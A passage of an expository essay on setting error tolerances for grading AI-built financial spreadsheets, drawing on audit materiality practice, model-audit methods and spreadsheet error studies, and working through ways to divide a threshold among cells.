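| EBITDA (80) | 1.6–2.4 | up to 2.0 | 2.4–4.0 | no range |
| Revenue (400) | 2.0–4.0 | up to 4.0 | 3.2–8.0 | 2.0–4.0 |
| Total assets (600) | 3.0–6.0 | up to 6.0 | 6.0–12.0 | 3.0–6.0 |

For pre-tax income, the top of the normal range at Firms B and D is the bottom of the normal range at Firms A and C. In practice the firms were closer together than you would expect from their manuals. Their average percentages of pre-tax profit ranged from 4.8% to 6.9%, or thresholds of 1.9 to 2.8 for the small company. CEAOB did not draw a statistical sample, so these averages may not hold for European audits in general.

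The FRC made a similar comparison of eight UK audit firms, using an invented company with pre-tax profit of £100 million and net assets of £500 million. With net assets as the base, the threshold could be anywhere from £1 million to £25 million. With profit as the base, four of the firms could set thresholds around twice as high as those of three others. After an earlier FRC review, in 2013, four of the six firms involved had introduced lower thresholds for profit.

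The most common materiality figure in published UK audit reports was 5% of profit. Some audit committee chairs told the FRC that they found this "standard" figure reassuring, but the FRC did not support using 5% for every audit.

There is less evidence on what users would choose. CEAOB asked its audit committee chairs how large an error would make the statements materially wrong. Their average answers were 5.7% of pre-tax profit and 1.7% of revenue, compared with 5.4% and 1.0% in the audits. This suggests auditors are somewhat stricter than the chairs would be. But the chairs were giving opinions, and they oversee the company's accounts rather than use them to decide whether to lend or invest.

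American data also show that auditors do more than apply a rule of thumb. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, studied the thresholds that auditors reported to the PCAOB during inspections. The amounts were related to income, revenue and assets, and the importance of each varied with the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. When thresholds were extremely loose, clients were also more likely to restate their accounts later. This doesn't prove that loose thresholds caused the restatements, but it is the best evidence here that the choice of threshold affects whether errors remain in the accounts.

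In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, the same researchers found that material misstatements were more common when managers declined to make corrections that auditors had proposed. They also linked these refusals to incentives to meet earnings targets. Users would therefore not necessarily accept an error that managers are willing to leave in the accounts.

### Errors above 5% that managers called immaterial

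Thresholds guide the search for errors, but someone must still judge whether each error found is material. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines 108 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked a company to explain why it had considered an error immaterial. The companies disclosed these errors between 2009 and 2015.

Many of the errors were far above 5% of earnings. In the 76 cases where managers compared the error with earnings, half reported that it misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more, and three-quarters reported a misstatement above 7.9%. The SEC challenged only about 16% of the explanations and explicitly disputed the size of the error in 6.4% of cases.

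These cases are unusual, because the SEC requested an explanation for only about 4% of the immaterial errors that companies disclosed and was more likely to ask about large ones. The figures also describe the worst period in each case. Even so, the cases show that regulators, managers and auditors can all accept an error well above the customary threshold.

Low earnings explain part of this. About half of the periods with errors above 5% had earnings that were unusually low or close to zero, which makes any error look large as a percentage. Managers often made this argument themselves, but when Acito and colleagues compared the supposedly low figures with the same company's figures in other years, they found 17% to 26% of the claims suspect. The SEC did not challenge any of them.

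Auditors may also be more lenient about old results than about the year they are auditing. In a larger set of corrected errors, the error exceeded 5% of earnings in 25.9% of the past years that companies corrected. When companies instead put the whole correction into the current year, it exceeded 5% in only 12.6% of those years.

Some managers also applied 5% to whichever base they were discussing, including assets and revenue. A percentage can't serve as a standard of accuracy until someone has chosen the base. At the median company in the sample, 5% gave a limit of $3 million for earnings but $84 million for assets. In the small company, 5% of total assets is 30, which equals its net income.

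### What the percentages can justify

A tolerance set at 5% of pre-tax income follows common audit practice. Auditing standards offer that figure as an example but don't require it, and no one has shown that errors begin to change decisions at that point. The regulators' reports show how often auditors use 5% without deriving it from users' behavior.

The questions auditors ask are better justified than the percentages they use, which come from convention. Auditors ask who will use the numbers, which figure matters to those users and how errors might add up. Applied to spreadsheets, these questions lead to different tolerances for different workbooks, for reasons that other people can check. A conventional percentage still has some value. If the designer commits to it and to the base before seeing any results, they can't choose whichever tolerance makes a favored AI system look best.

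The choice of base deserves more care than the exact percentage. The Big Four's average percentages for pre-tax income differ by a factor of about 1.4, but changing the base can alter the threshold more. At Firm A's average percentages, the small company's threshold is 2.2 with pre-tax income, 3.1 with revenue and 4.7 with total assets.

The guidance may change, because IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision of ISA 320, with research and a project proposal in 2027, a draft in 2028 and a final standard in 2029. CEAOB has asked standard setters to include illustrative percentage ranges for the most common bases. If IAASB included them, auditors might agree more often, but agreement alone would not show that the percentages reflect the size of error that matters to users.

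## Whether the auditor's reasoning fits a workbook, and which output to base the threshold on

*FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) tests AI models on calculations that analysts do at investment firms. It compares the accuracy those firms need with the materiality thresholds in financial reporting, under which errors below 5% may be immaterial and larger ones need close attention. But it does not use the auditor's 5% as a grading tolerance. Its grader accepts only an exact match and gives no partial credit.

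Mateega and colleagues argue that an AI that gets 80% of its answers right saves little time, since an analyst still has to check every number. This doesn't quite contradict the auditor's 5%, which concerns how far off a number is rather than how often an AI is right. They may be right, but their argument doesn't help a designer decide whether to pass an EBITDA of 79.9 when the reference value is 80.

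Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *FinSheet-Bench*. They warn that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent millions in investment decisions, but their grader accepts numbers within 5% of the reference value. They chose 5% because their reference values are rounded, for example to one decimal for multiples. That rounding can account for 5% of a multiple of 1.0 but only 0.4% of a multiple of 12.3. The tolerance therefore suits a multiple of 1.0 but is about 12 times wider than rounding requires for 12.3. Neither team worked out how large an error would change an investor's decision.

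### What graders and auditors have in common

An auditor and a grader both have to decide whether a difference matters to someone who will act on the number, and both have to accept harmless differences. The closest professional parallel to grading a spreadsheet is model audit, in which specialists review the spreadsheet behind a large loan or acquisition and also judge errors by their consequences. *Identifying and managing model risk for stronger decision making*, by the Australian accounting firm Pitcher Partners, holds that an error matters most when it makes a material difference to the model's output or the decision that depends on it.

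*A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2007) describes how reviewers check models in the City of London, the UK's main financial district. They first inspect the formulas cell by cell, and a model often has 1,000 to 10,000 distinct formulas. They then check that the model treats interest and tax correctly and matches the terms of the loan. Finally, they change key inputs, such as interest rates and revenue, to see how the results respond. A review takes from 25 to many hundreds of hours. Some firms report only the procedures they performed, while others state that the model is "free of material error."

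Operis, which specializes in model audit, ranks errors much as a grader with materiality-based tolerances would. It teaches its reviewers to describe each problem by its effect on cash flows, investors' returns and cover ratios, which compare a project's cash with its debt or debt payments. Managers then put the most material problems first. According to Operis' *model audit the why and the how*, the firm accepts up to £20 million of liability for its opinions, so it has a financial reason to find errors that matter.

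None of these descriptions gives a number at which an error becomes material. Operis promises a model that is "free of material error" but also one that is "100% accurate," which is a much stricter standard. Forvis Mazars' *Credible model audit for the AI era* points out that "model auditor" is an unregulated title and that practices vary widely, so there is no official definition to rely on. A designer can use the reviewers' choice of outputs but has to find the thresholds elsewhere.

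Reviewers also don't check less because of materiality. Pitcher Partners examines every distinct formula and considers the effect on the decision when judging what it finds.

### How much errors in working spreadsheets change the results

Separating harmless spreadsheet errors from harmful ones would help a grader little if most errors had large effects. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) measured those effects in 25 workbooks from five organizations. Two researchers examined each workbook independently and discussed every suspected error with the workbook's builder. They then corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

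They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the workbooks. The other nine had none.

| Change when the researchers corrected the error | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| No change | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| 10% to 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| No percentage, because the original value was zero | 4 |

About 80% of the errors therefore changed the result by less than 10% or not at all. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but considered the result close enough. Powell and colleagues note that the developers may have been wrong about how much accuracy they needed.

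The results for whole workbooks are less reassuring. Eleven workbooks had at least one error that changed a number, and the study reports the largest percentage effect for ten of them. That effect was above 5% in nine workbooks and above 15% in eight. In the tenth, no measured effect exceeded 3.6%, but the largest error in dollars was $13.9 million. A 5% tolerance could have passed that error, and whether it should have depends on what the organization used the workbook to decide.

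The sample was small, and the organizations volunteered. All five workbooks from one consulting company were free of errors, which *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) describes as very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the other 20 workbooks, 11 had an error that changed a number.

The researchers may also have missed errors. In an earlier study of 50 workbooks by the same team, inspectors averaged 3.25 hours per workbook. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that this was too little time to find some of the mistakes that software can't detect. In the study of 25 workbooks, the developers could explain their formulas, but Powell and colleagues still couldn't practically check most of the input data. AI systems may make different mistakes from the people in these studies, so the percentages are a reason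 to test for harmless errors but not a forecast of how many there will be.

### When the grader already has the answer

Auditors accept some imprecision because testing every transaction would cost too much and because accounts contain estimates, such as how long a machine will last. A grader has a reference value for every cell it checks and can compare them all with little effort, so it is reasonable to ask why it should allow any difference.

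Auditors take samples because of the cost of testing, which is also partly why they set performance materiality below overall materiality. Overall materiality depends on whether an error could change a reader's decision. Auditors ask this even about an error whose exact size they know, and a grader can ask the same question.

Estimates are a weaker reason for tolerance in grading than in auditing. A forecast contains more guesswork than a set of accounts, but if the task supplies a growth rate of 2%, uncertainty about real growth doesn't excuse a mistake in using that rate.

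Model reviewers can be very strict when they have something to compare with. Some build a *shadow model*, a second model that should give the same results as the client's. *Spreadsheet Assurance by "Control Around" is a Viable Alternative* (Ettema, Janssen and de Swart, 2008) proposes this as a cheaper method than auditing every distinct formula, and treats any difference between the two models as a possible error. Forvis Mazars' *Professional model audit* says its reviewers continue until the two models "fully reconcile." These reviewers don't stop when the results are within 5%, and their shadow model is much like a grader's reference workbook.

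However, a grader usually can't ask the spreadsheet's author why two numbers differ, as a reviewer can, so it has to allow for rounding and for any choice of method the instructions left open.

The objection still limits what materiality can justify. Suppose the task supplies all the small company's inputs and permits only one method, and the AI reports EBITDA of 79 instead of 80. The debt ratio becomes 3.49, still within the loan's limit of 3.50, so the lender's decision doesn't change. But no correct calculation gives 79. A grader should fail this answer if it is testing whether the AI can do the calculation, but might pass it if it is testing whether the lender could use the workbook. Materiality gives the largest tolerance that the workbook's user could accept, and the designer can set a much smaller one when there is little rounding to allow for.

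### When someone reuses the workbook

People often use spreadsheets for purposes their builders didn't plan. *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (2007) describes a London insurance company that had 18,000 spreadsheets on its server in 1999. When the company asked staff to archive the files they no longer used, they archived only 700. Staff built new models by cutting and pasting parts of old ones.

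Large transactions have the same problem. Croll reports that parties to a loan increasingly use the audited model, possibly for more than 20 years, to test whether the borrower is meeting the loan's conditions. Verdigris' *Model layout* warns against turning a model that sets a project's prices into a model for its lenders. A pricing model adjusts the price when costs change, but lenders presumably want to see what happens when costs rise and the price stays the same.

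Auditors can't know every reader either, so they plan for users as a group. A designer can list the likely users, which should include people who didn't ask for the workbook, and apply the strictest of their limits. Forvis Mazars' *Six criteria for selecting a professional model auditor* calls such people "Reliance Parties" when they want to rely on a model audit that someone else arranged.

This doesn't help with unforeseen uses. An EBITDA error of 1.0 makes no difference to the lender, but a buyer might later use the same workbook to value the company. After 25% tax, the error changes next year's cash flow by 0.75, which moves the terminal value by 0.75/0.07 = 10.7. The designer should therefore publish the purpose along with the grade, so that a pass means only "accurate enough to test the loan's limit." The risk of reuse is another reason to keep the tolerance close to the noise floor.

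### When a small difference comes from a wrong formula

A small error in a workbook can become large when someone changes an input. Suppose the small company's workbook also contains an inflation rate of 2.1%, and the AI's terminal value formula uses it instead of the 2% growth rate. The result is 30/(0.09 − 0.021) = 434.8, only 1.4% above the correct 428.6. The difference of 6.2 is smaller than the 6.9 that rounded inputs could cause. If a user later raises inflation to 4%, the workbook gives 600, although the correct value is still 428.6.

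If inflation had also been 2%, the error would have had no effect at first. Powell and colleagues found that a common reason for errors with zero impact was that the formula referred to a wrong cell that held the same value as the right one. Forty percent of the errors they confirmed had no effect on the result, so even requiring results to match exactly would not have caught them.

Professional reviewers disagree about how far to rely on a model's results. Operis' *project finance modelling* treats the key results as the main check and gives less weight to "bizarre formulas." Operis also argues that a cell-by-cell review can miss problems such as a cost deducted twice on different sheets. BDO's *Financial Modelling & Assurance Services* (2024) argues that comparing a model with a shadow model doesn't reveal faults that appear only when the inputs change, so BDO also reviews every cell. Both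 firms are selling their own method, but the inflation example supports BDO's point.

A grader can find many of these faults by changing inputs in both the AI's workbook and the reference workbook, recalculating, and comparing how the outputs change. Forvis Mazars' *Financial Model Review* (2025) recommends a similar technique called a delta sheet, in which the reviewer saves a copy of the original values, changes an input, and subtracts the saved values from the new ones. Raising inflation from 2.1% to 4% should not change the terminal value, but in the faulty workbook the terminal value rises by 165.

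This only works if the AI's workbook contains working formulas and the grader can find the right input cells. It also misses a fault if none of the tests changes the relevant input. The objection therefore still applies to any grader that checks only one set of results, even if that grader requires an exact match.

### From a user to a threshold

The designer first names the model user and the decision that person has to make. The designer then lists the outputs the decision depends on and finds the smallest change in each one that could alter the decision.

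Starting from the decision the workbook supports gives a shorter list of key outputs than looking for cells that no other formula uses. Powell and colleagues had expected most workbooks to calculate a few key outputs, but many had hundreds or thousands of final results. Forvis Mazars has reviewers identify the key outputs when they plan a review, and its list of common errors mentions investors' returns, debt cover ratios and loan conditions.

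Suppose three people use the small company's workbook. The lender wants to know whether the company is within its debt limit. A buyer can acquire the business for $420 million, including its debt, and will do so if the terminal value is at least $420 million. A manager will freeze hiring if pre-tax income is below $37 million. The last column shows how far EBITDA would have to fall to change each decision if nothing else were wrong. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

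| Model user | Key output | Reference value | Decision changes at | Smallest change that matters | Same change expressed as EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Net debt/EBITDA | 3.45 | 3.50 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Buyer | Terminal value | 428.6 | 420 | 8.6 | 0.80 |
| Manager | Pre-tax income | 40 | 37 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each dollar of EBITDA moves the terminal value by about $10.70, as calculated above, so an EBITDA error of 0.80 can lower the buyer's valuation by 8.6. If all three people will use the workbook, the buyer's limit applies.

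The buyer might look at the rate of return instead. At a price of 420, it is 30/420 plus 2% growth, or 9.14%, which is just above the required 9%. A drop of 0.14 percentage points could reverse the decision, but a 5% tolerance would accept anything from about 8.7% to 9.6%.

Some fields have customary cut-offs. For infrastructure projects that governments and private companies undertake together, the training slides in IIM Mumbai's *PPP Project Financing and PPP Audit* use the ratio of a project's available cash to its debt payments. Above 1.25, the project can go ahead without public support. Between 1.0 and 1.25, it may need a guarantee, and below 1.0 it needs a subsidy or a new structure. If the correct ratio is 1.27, an error of just over 0.02 could change the government's decision, but a 5% tolerance would allow an error of about 0.06.

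The direction of an error matters too. Overstating the small company's EBITDA can't create a false breach of the loan, but it makes the company look safer than it is. With EBITDA of 81.2, the debt ratio is 3.40, which doubles the apparent room below the loan's limit. A lender may care about that room, so using the same tolerance in both directions is a sensible default.

When the correct value is far from the cut-off, the method can give an absurdly wide limit. If the small company's net debt were 160, its debt ratio would be 2.0, and EBITDA could be understated by 43% before the ratio reached 3.50. No competent lender would accept a workbook with an error that large. The designer should look for smaller decisions that depend on the same ratio, such as the interest rate the lender charges. If there are none, a percentage fixed in advance can serve as an upper limit.

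Many tasks have no cut-off, because they ask for a valuation without mentioning a price. The designer could add a cut-off to the instructions, or ask several people who do that job how large a change in the valuation would make them act differently. They should answer before seeing any AI results. If their answers vary widely, the task probably doesn't specify the decision clearly enough.

### Why pre-tax income can be the wrong base

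An overall materiality of 2.0, based on the small company's pre-tax income, is stricter than the manager needs but too loose for the buyer. If an error of that size carries into next year's cash flow, it moves the terminal value by 21.4, which exceeds the buyer's limit of 8.6.

The effect on the owners is even larger. After subtracting net debt of 276, their shares are worth 152.6, so an error of 21.4 is 5% of the company's value but 14% of the value of the shares. A designer grading a valuation for someone buying the shares should base the threshold on their value.

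Pre-tax income also leaves out some of the inputs that matter most in a valuation. The mistaken 10% discount rate from the earlier example lowers the terminal value but doesn't change pre-tax income. An error in planned spending on equipment can reduce next year's cash flow by its full amount but affect profit only gradually, through depreciation. The threshold for a valuation workbook should therefore be based on the valuation or the rate of return, while pre-tax income remains a good base for the manager's budget.

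## Dividing the threshold among cells by size and influence

A threshold for a key output limits the total error allowed in it, but many cells feed that output and each can be slightly wrong. A designer who also grades those cells has to decide how much of the threshold to allot to each.

EBITDA is the simplest figure to try this on, because the small company's four cost lines feed directly into it. Let T, the threshold for EBITDA, be 2.0, the overall materiality from pre-tax income. The same amount works for both because an error in EBITDA changes pre-tax income dollar for dollar. Using the buyer's stricter limit of 0.80 instead would reduce every tolerance in the comparison to 40% of its size. Suppose the task supplies revenue, so only the costs of 200, 100, 16 and 4 can differ from the reference.

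### Five rules applied to the cost lines

Write b for the reference value of a cost line and Σb for the sum of all four, which is 320.

- Flat: every line gets T.
- Uniform percentage: every line gets the same percentage of its own value. T is 2.5% of EBITDA, so a designer might use 2.5% throughout.
- Proportional: each line gets T·b/Σb.
- Square root: each line gets T·√(b/Σb).
- Influence: each line gets a share of T divided by |∂output/∂cell|. That divisor is the slope, the amount by which the output moves when the cell changes by 1.

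The table shows the resulting tolerances in millions of dollars. The last two columns show the combined error in EBITDA when every line is off by its full tolerance. The first of these is the sum of the errors, which applies if they all move EBITDA in the same direction. The second is the square root of the sum of their squares, which applies if they are independent.

| Rule | Line of 200 | Line of 100 | Line of 16 | Line of 4 | Combined, same direction | Combined, independent |
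|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Uniform 2.5% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Proportional | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Square root | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 3.37 | 2.0 |
| Influence, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An archived PCAOB sampling standard has auditors consider how much misstatement one account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. Under the flat rule, that amount is 2.0 for each cost line, provided the other three are right. But four errors of 2.0 can move EBITDA by 8.0. That is why the PCAOB requires tolerable misstatement to be lower than overall materiality, although AS 2105 gives no formula for how much lower.

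A uniform 2.5% tolerance is inconsistent with T. The company's costs are four times its EBITDA, so a 2.5% error in costs equals 10% of EBITDA. That percentage is higher for companies with thinner margins.

The proportional rule also gives every line the same percentage, but it derives the percentage from T (2.0/320 = 0.625%). If every line passes, EBITDA can't be wrong by more than 2.0. The rule is too strict for the smallest line, where the tolerance of 0.025 is half the 0.05 error that rounding to the nearest 0.1 can cause. If revenue could differ too, Σb would rise to 720 and that tolerance would fall to 0.011.

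A minimum tolerance solves this for the cost lines. Raising the smallest tolerance to 0.05 increases the largest possible total only from 2.0 to 2.025. This gives the combined rule from Python's equality test, max(a, p·|r|), with a = 0.05 and p = 0.625%, and this time there is a reason for both values.

The square-root rule allows a larger percentage error on smaller lines. From the largest line to the smallest, the four tolerances are 0.8%, 1.1%, 2.8% and 5.6% of the line.

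The influence rule doesn't depend on the size of a line. An extra dollar of cost in any of the four lines lowers EBITDA by a dollar, so every slope has an absolute value of 1 and equal shares of T give each line a tolerance of 0.5. A designer could just as well divide T in proportion to size before dividing by the slope, because the slope only converts an amount of output into an amount of input and doesn't determine how much of T each input should have.

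### Where the square root comes from

The square root depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors in different lines are independent and no more likely to be positive than negative. The average square of the total error is then the sum of the lines' average squares, as with rounding errors. Suppose each tolerance t is k standard deviations of its line's error. If the tolerances satisfy

t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + t₄² = T²,

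then T is k standard deviations of the total error. For errors that follow a bell curve, a total beyond T is then exactly as unlikely as a single line beyond its own tolerance.

Many divisions satisfy that equation, including a tolerance of 1.0 for every line, since four squares of 1.0 add up to 4. Size matters only under the second assumption, that each line is the sum of many similar entries, each with its own independent error. A line of 200 then has twice as many entries as a line of 100, so its average squared error is twice as large. If t² grows in proportion to b and the squares add up to T², then t² = T²·b/Σb, so t = T·√(b/Σb).

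Under this rule, splitting a line does not change the combined allowance. If the expert divides the line of 200 into two lines of 100, each gets 1.12, and √(1.12² + 1.12²) is again 1.58. The proportional rule also preserves the combined allowance, since 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25. Under the flat rule, splitting a line in two doubles its allowance, so a more detailed breakdown would be graded more leniently.

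Even when errors are independent, the total can exceed T under this rule, though it is unlikely to. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere within its tolerance, the total exceeds 2.0 about 8% of the time.

### When errors share a cause

Errors in a spreadsheet are often not independent, because one assumption can affect many rows. Suppose the workbook calculates all four costs by applying inflation to last year's figures, and the AI uses 2.75% where the task says 2%. Every cost is then 0.735% too high. The four errors are 1.47, 0.74, 0.12 and 0.03, and all pass under the square-root rule. Together they lower EBITDA by 2.35, which is more than T. The proportional rule catches this mistake, because its tolerance for the largest line is 1.25 and the error there is 1.47.

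In the worst case, all four errors are at the limit in the same direction, and EBITDA is off by 3.37. Most cases lie somewhere between that and full independence. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always move together, the combined error is

√((1 − ρ)·Σt² + ρ·(Σt)²).

With ρ = 0.5, the square-root tolerances combine to 2.77. To bring that back to 2.0, the designer would multiply each tolerance by 0.72, which gives 1.14, 0.81, 0.32 and 0.16. The designer could estimate ρ from many past attempts at similar tasks, but would have to guess it for a new task, and the cautious guess is 1.

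### How auditors divide materiality

Auditors have had methods for dividing materiality among accounts since at least the 1980s. *Audit Technology and Preferences for Auditing Standards* (Kinney, 1986) cites a 1983 article by Zuber, Leisenring, Kinney and Elliott on allocating materiality to control the risk of missing a material error, as an example of what "structured" audit firms do. Those firms use formal rules for combining test results, and are more likely to think that different auditors should reach the same opinion in the same situation. Unstructured firms leave more to the judgment of the auditor in the field. A grading program is at the structured end, since it can only apply a tolerance that someone has specified.

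The same problem arises in a group audit, where a lead auditor must set a threshold for each subsidiary. Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) takes a group with five equal subsidiaries and overall materiality of $5 million. The proportional rule gives each subsidiary $1 million, which the article considers wasteful because it makes the group's risk extremely low. Under the flat rule, each subsidiary gets nearly $5 million, and if the auditors accept a 5% chance of missing a material error in each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

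The article recommends a maximum total of $12.5 million, or 2.5 times overall materiality. In the Journal of Accountancy model, that multiple depends on how many of the five subsidiaries could contain a missed error at the same time. The chance of more than one is 2.3%, just over the model's 2% limit, while the chance of more than two is only 0.12%. Each subsidiary therefore gets $2.5 million, so that two errors of that size add up to the overall materiality of $5 million.

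That result is sensitive to the accepted level of risk. If the risk were 2.5% instead of 2%, the model would allow for one missed error, and the multiple would double from 2.5 to 5. Each subsidiary would then get the full $5 million, the extreme that the article warns against. The Journal of Accountancy model also doesn't explicitly cover errors with a common cause, or errors too small to matter in one subsidiary that add up across several. It relies on group-wide controls and communication between audit teams to reduce both risks, but a grader has no such controls over the workbook it receives.

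Still, the article's multiples are close to those the square-root rule gives. For five equal parts, the rule allows a total of √5 times T, or about 2.24T. For three equal parts, it allows about 1.73T, compared with the article's 2T.

For subsidiaries of different sizes, the Journal of Accountancy article offers a choice between shares proportional to revenue and shares proportional to the square root of revenue. If the total is $2.5 million, a subsidiary with a tenth of the group's revenue gets $250,000 under the first method. Under the second, the auditor divides the square root of the subsidiary's revenue by the sum of all five subsidiaries' square roots and multiplies the result by the total, which gives about $360,000. Like the square-root rule, the second method makes shares grow with the square root of size, but it lets the auditor fix the total first. With a total of 2.0, it gives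 the cost lines 0.94, 0.66, 0.27 and 0.13.

Square-root shares reduce the number of items an auditor must test, but they save a grader no work. The CEAOB sampling formula makes the number of test items for a line proportional to b/t, its size divided by its tolerance, so an extra dollar of tolerance saves work in proportion to b/t². The auditor can therefore save work by shifting tolerance to lines where b/t² is higher. Total work is lowest when b/t² is the same for every line, which makes t proportional to √b. With a confidence factor of 2, the cost lines need about 909 test items under this division and 1,280 under the proportional one. A grader compares every cell anyway, so a tight tolerance takes no more work than a loose one.

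### Whether to divide the threshold at all

Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, point out that auditing standards require a threshold for each component but give no method for setting it. In their view, the methods auditors use vary and lack theoretical support.

A newer standard has applied to group audits for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, according to IAASB's *Introduction to International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), but guidance for auditors still consists largely of factors to consider. *Auditing groups a risk based approach to component scoping*, from the UK accounting institute ICAEW, lists the number of components, the risks specific to each, past misstatements, and how far the group's large balances are split among components. Auditors are to weigh these factors instead of standard percentages,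 or in addition to them.

The threshold does not always need to be divided. Journal of Accountancy's *Qualitative considerations for allocating materiality to components in a group audit* (2014) gives the example of unpaid customer bills at several subsidiaries that share one accounting system. If the auditor tests all the bills as a single amount, the threshold for the whole group can apply because there are no separate results to add up. CEAOB notes that software that tests every transaction can also remove the risk of errors adding up.

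A grader can do the same by comparing EBITDA itself with the reference and allowing a difference of 2.0. Any combination of cost errors that moves EBITDA by more than that fails, whatever the tolerances on the separate lines. This check removes the main argument for strict proportional shares and makes the 8% risk under the square-root rule much less worrying.

Each line still needs its own tolerance because offsetting errors can leave the total correct. The AI might also have typed 80 into the EBITDA cell instead of writing a formula, so a correct total would not show that the lines above it are correct.

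When the grader divides T, it should divide it only among the cells where an error can start. An error of 1.0 in a cost line also appears in EBITDA and pre-tax income, and in smaller amounts in tax and net income. If each of these cells had a share of T, the same error would count against T several times. The grader can calculate tolerances for cells that depend on EBITDA directly from T. An EBITDA error of 2.0 changes tax by 0.5 and net income by 1.5, so those are the matching tolerances.

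### Influence on the terminal value

The size-based rules fail when cells have different units, because it makes no sense to add a cash flow of 30 to a discount rate of 0.09 and give each its share of the sum. Dividing the threshold according to influence avoids this problem. The closest equivalent in the audit sources is in the ICPAK manual, where an individual item's materiality can depend on how an error in it would affect key ratios, including limits on borrowing.

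The terminal value is F/(r − g), where F is next year's cash flow, r the discount rate and g the growth rate. A 5% threshold on 428.6 is 21.4. The slopes are

- with respect to F: 1/(r − g) = 14.3, so an extra $1 million of cash flow adds $14.3 million;
- with respect to r: −F/(r − g)² = −30/0.07², or about −6.1 for each 0.1 percentage point;
- with respect to g: the same amount with a plus sign.

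Dividing 21.4 by 61.2 (the effect of a full percentage point) gives a tolerance of 0.35 percentage points for either rate when the other inputs are right. That is 3.9% of the discount rate but 17.5% of the growth rate. The cash flow may differ by 21.4/14.3 = 1.5, which is 5% of its value.

A change of one percentage point in either rate moves the terminal value by about the same amount, but a 1% relative change in the discount rate has a larger effect because the discount rate is much larger than the growth rate. Raising the discount rate by 1% (from 9% to 9.09%) moves the terminal value by about r/(r − g) = 1.29%, while a 1% change in the growth rate moves it by only g/(r − g) = 0.29%.

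A uniform 5% tolerance is too loose for the discount rate and too tight for the growth rate. It accepts a discount rate of 9.45%, which gives a terminal value of 30/0.0745 = 402.7, or 6.0% too low, and a rate of 8.55%, which gives a value 6.9% too high. Yet it allows the growth rate to move by only 0.1 points, although a move of 0.35 points would keep the terminal value within the threshold. If all three inputs are off by 5% in the direction that raises the terminal value, the result is 488.4, which is 14% too high.

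A tolerance of 0.35 points for just one of the rates uses up the whole threshold. If the discount rate is 0.35 points too low and the growth rate 0.35 points too high, the terminal value is 476.2, or 11% above the correct figure. Giving each rate half the threshold, or 0.175 points, limits the error to about 5.3%. This is slightly above 5% because the tolerances are based on a slope, which treats the terminal value as a straight line when it actually follows a curve.

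Errors with a common cause, which were the worst case for the cost lines, can cancel out for these two rates. If the AI uses an inflation forecast that is too high and this raises both rates by 0.3 points, the gap between them stays at 7 points and the terminal value doesn't change. The designer therefore needs to keep the signs of the slopes when working out how errors combine, and drop them only when setting the tolerance for a single cell.

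These tolerances apply only to rates the AI has to estimate or derive. A rate stated in the instructions must match exactly, whatever its influence.

### How to measure a slope

A designer can find these slopes without calculus by changing one input slightly in the reference workbook, recalculating, and measuring how far the key output moves. Raising the discount rate to 9.1% lowers the terminal value by 6.0 to 422.5, and cutting the rate to 8.9% raises the value by 6.2 to 434.8. The average change is 6.1 for each 0.1 percentage point, the same as the formula gives.

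The size of the step affects the estimated slope. Raising the discount rate by a full point, to 10%, lowers the terminal value by 53.6, which gives an estimated slope of only 5.4 for each 0.1 point. A step of a trillionth of a point would be too small, because the output would change so little that inexact storage of decimals could distort the result. A good step is about as large as the likely tolerance, because the slope has to be right over that range.

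To test a cell that contains a formula, the program replaces the formula with its current value plus the step, recalculates, and then restores the formula. A workbook with 594 cells to test needs 1,188 recalculations if the program moves each cell's value both up and down. The program only has to run these once per task, since it can store the tolerances next to the reference values.

Recalculating also captures indirect effects that are easy to miss when reading formulas. Suppose the cost line of 200 is a formula that takes half of revenue. An extra dollar of revenue then also raises costs by 50 cents, so EBITDA rises by only 50 cents and the tolerance for revenue is twice what the EBITDA formula alone would give. If the AI typed 200 into its own workbook instead, the slope there would be 1. Taking slopes from the reference workbook gives every AI system the same tolerances, and a grader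 can detect the typed number by also changing the inputs in the AI's workbook.

### Where slopes mislead

A slope describes how a result changes near an input's current value, so it is unreliable for formulas that jump. Many financial models have a cell that selects a scenario, for example 1 for the expected case and 2 for a pessimistic one. Changing it from 1 to 1.01 may have no effect or may produce an error, depending on how the expert wrote the formula. Neither gives a usable slope, and only an exact match makes sense for such a cell.

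An output can also jump when a ratio crosses a limit. Suppose the lender charges the small company an extra 3.0 of interest whenever its debt ratio is above 3.50. A small change in EBITDA normally changes pre-tax income by the same amount, so a threshold of 2.0 on pre-tax income gives EBITDA a tolerance of 2.0. But if EBITDA is 78.5 instead of 80, the ratio rises to 3.52 and the extra interest applies. Pre-tax income then falls by 4.5, although the EBITDA error is only 1.5. The tolerance for understating EBITDA therefore has to stop at 1.14, where the ratio reaches 3.50.

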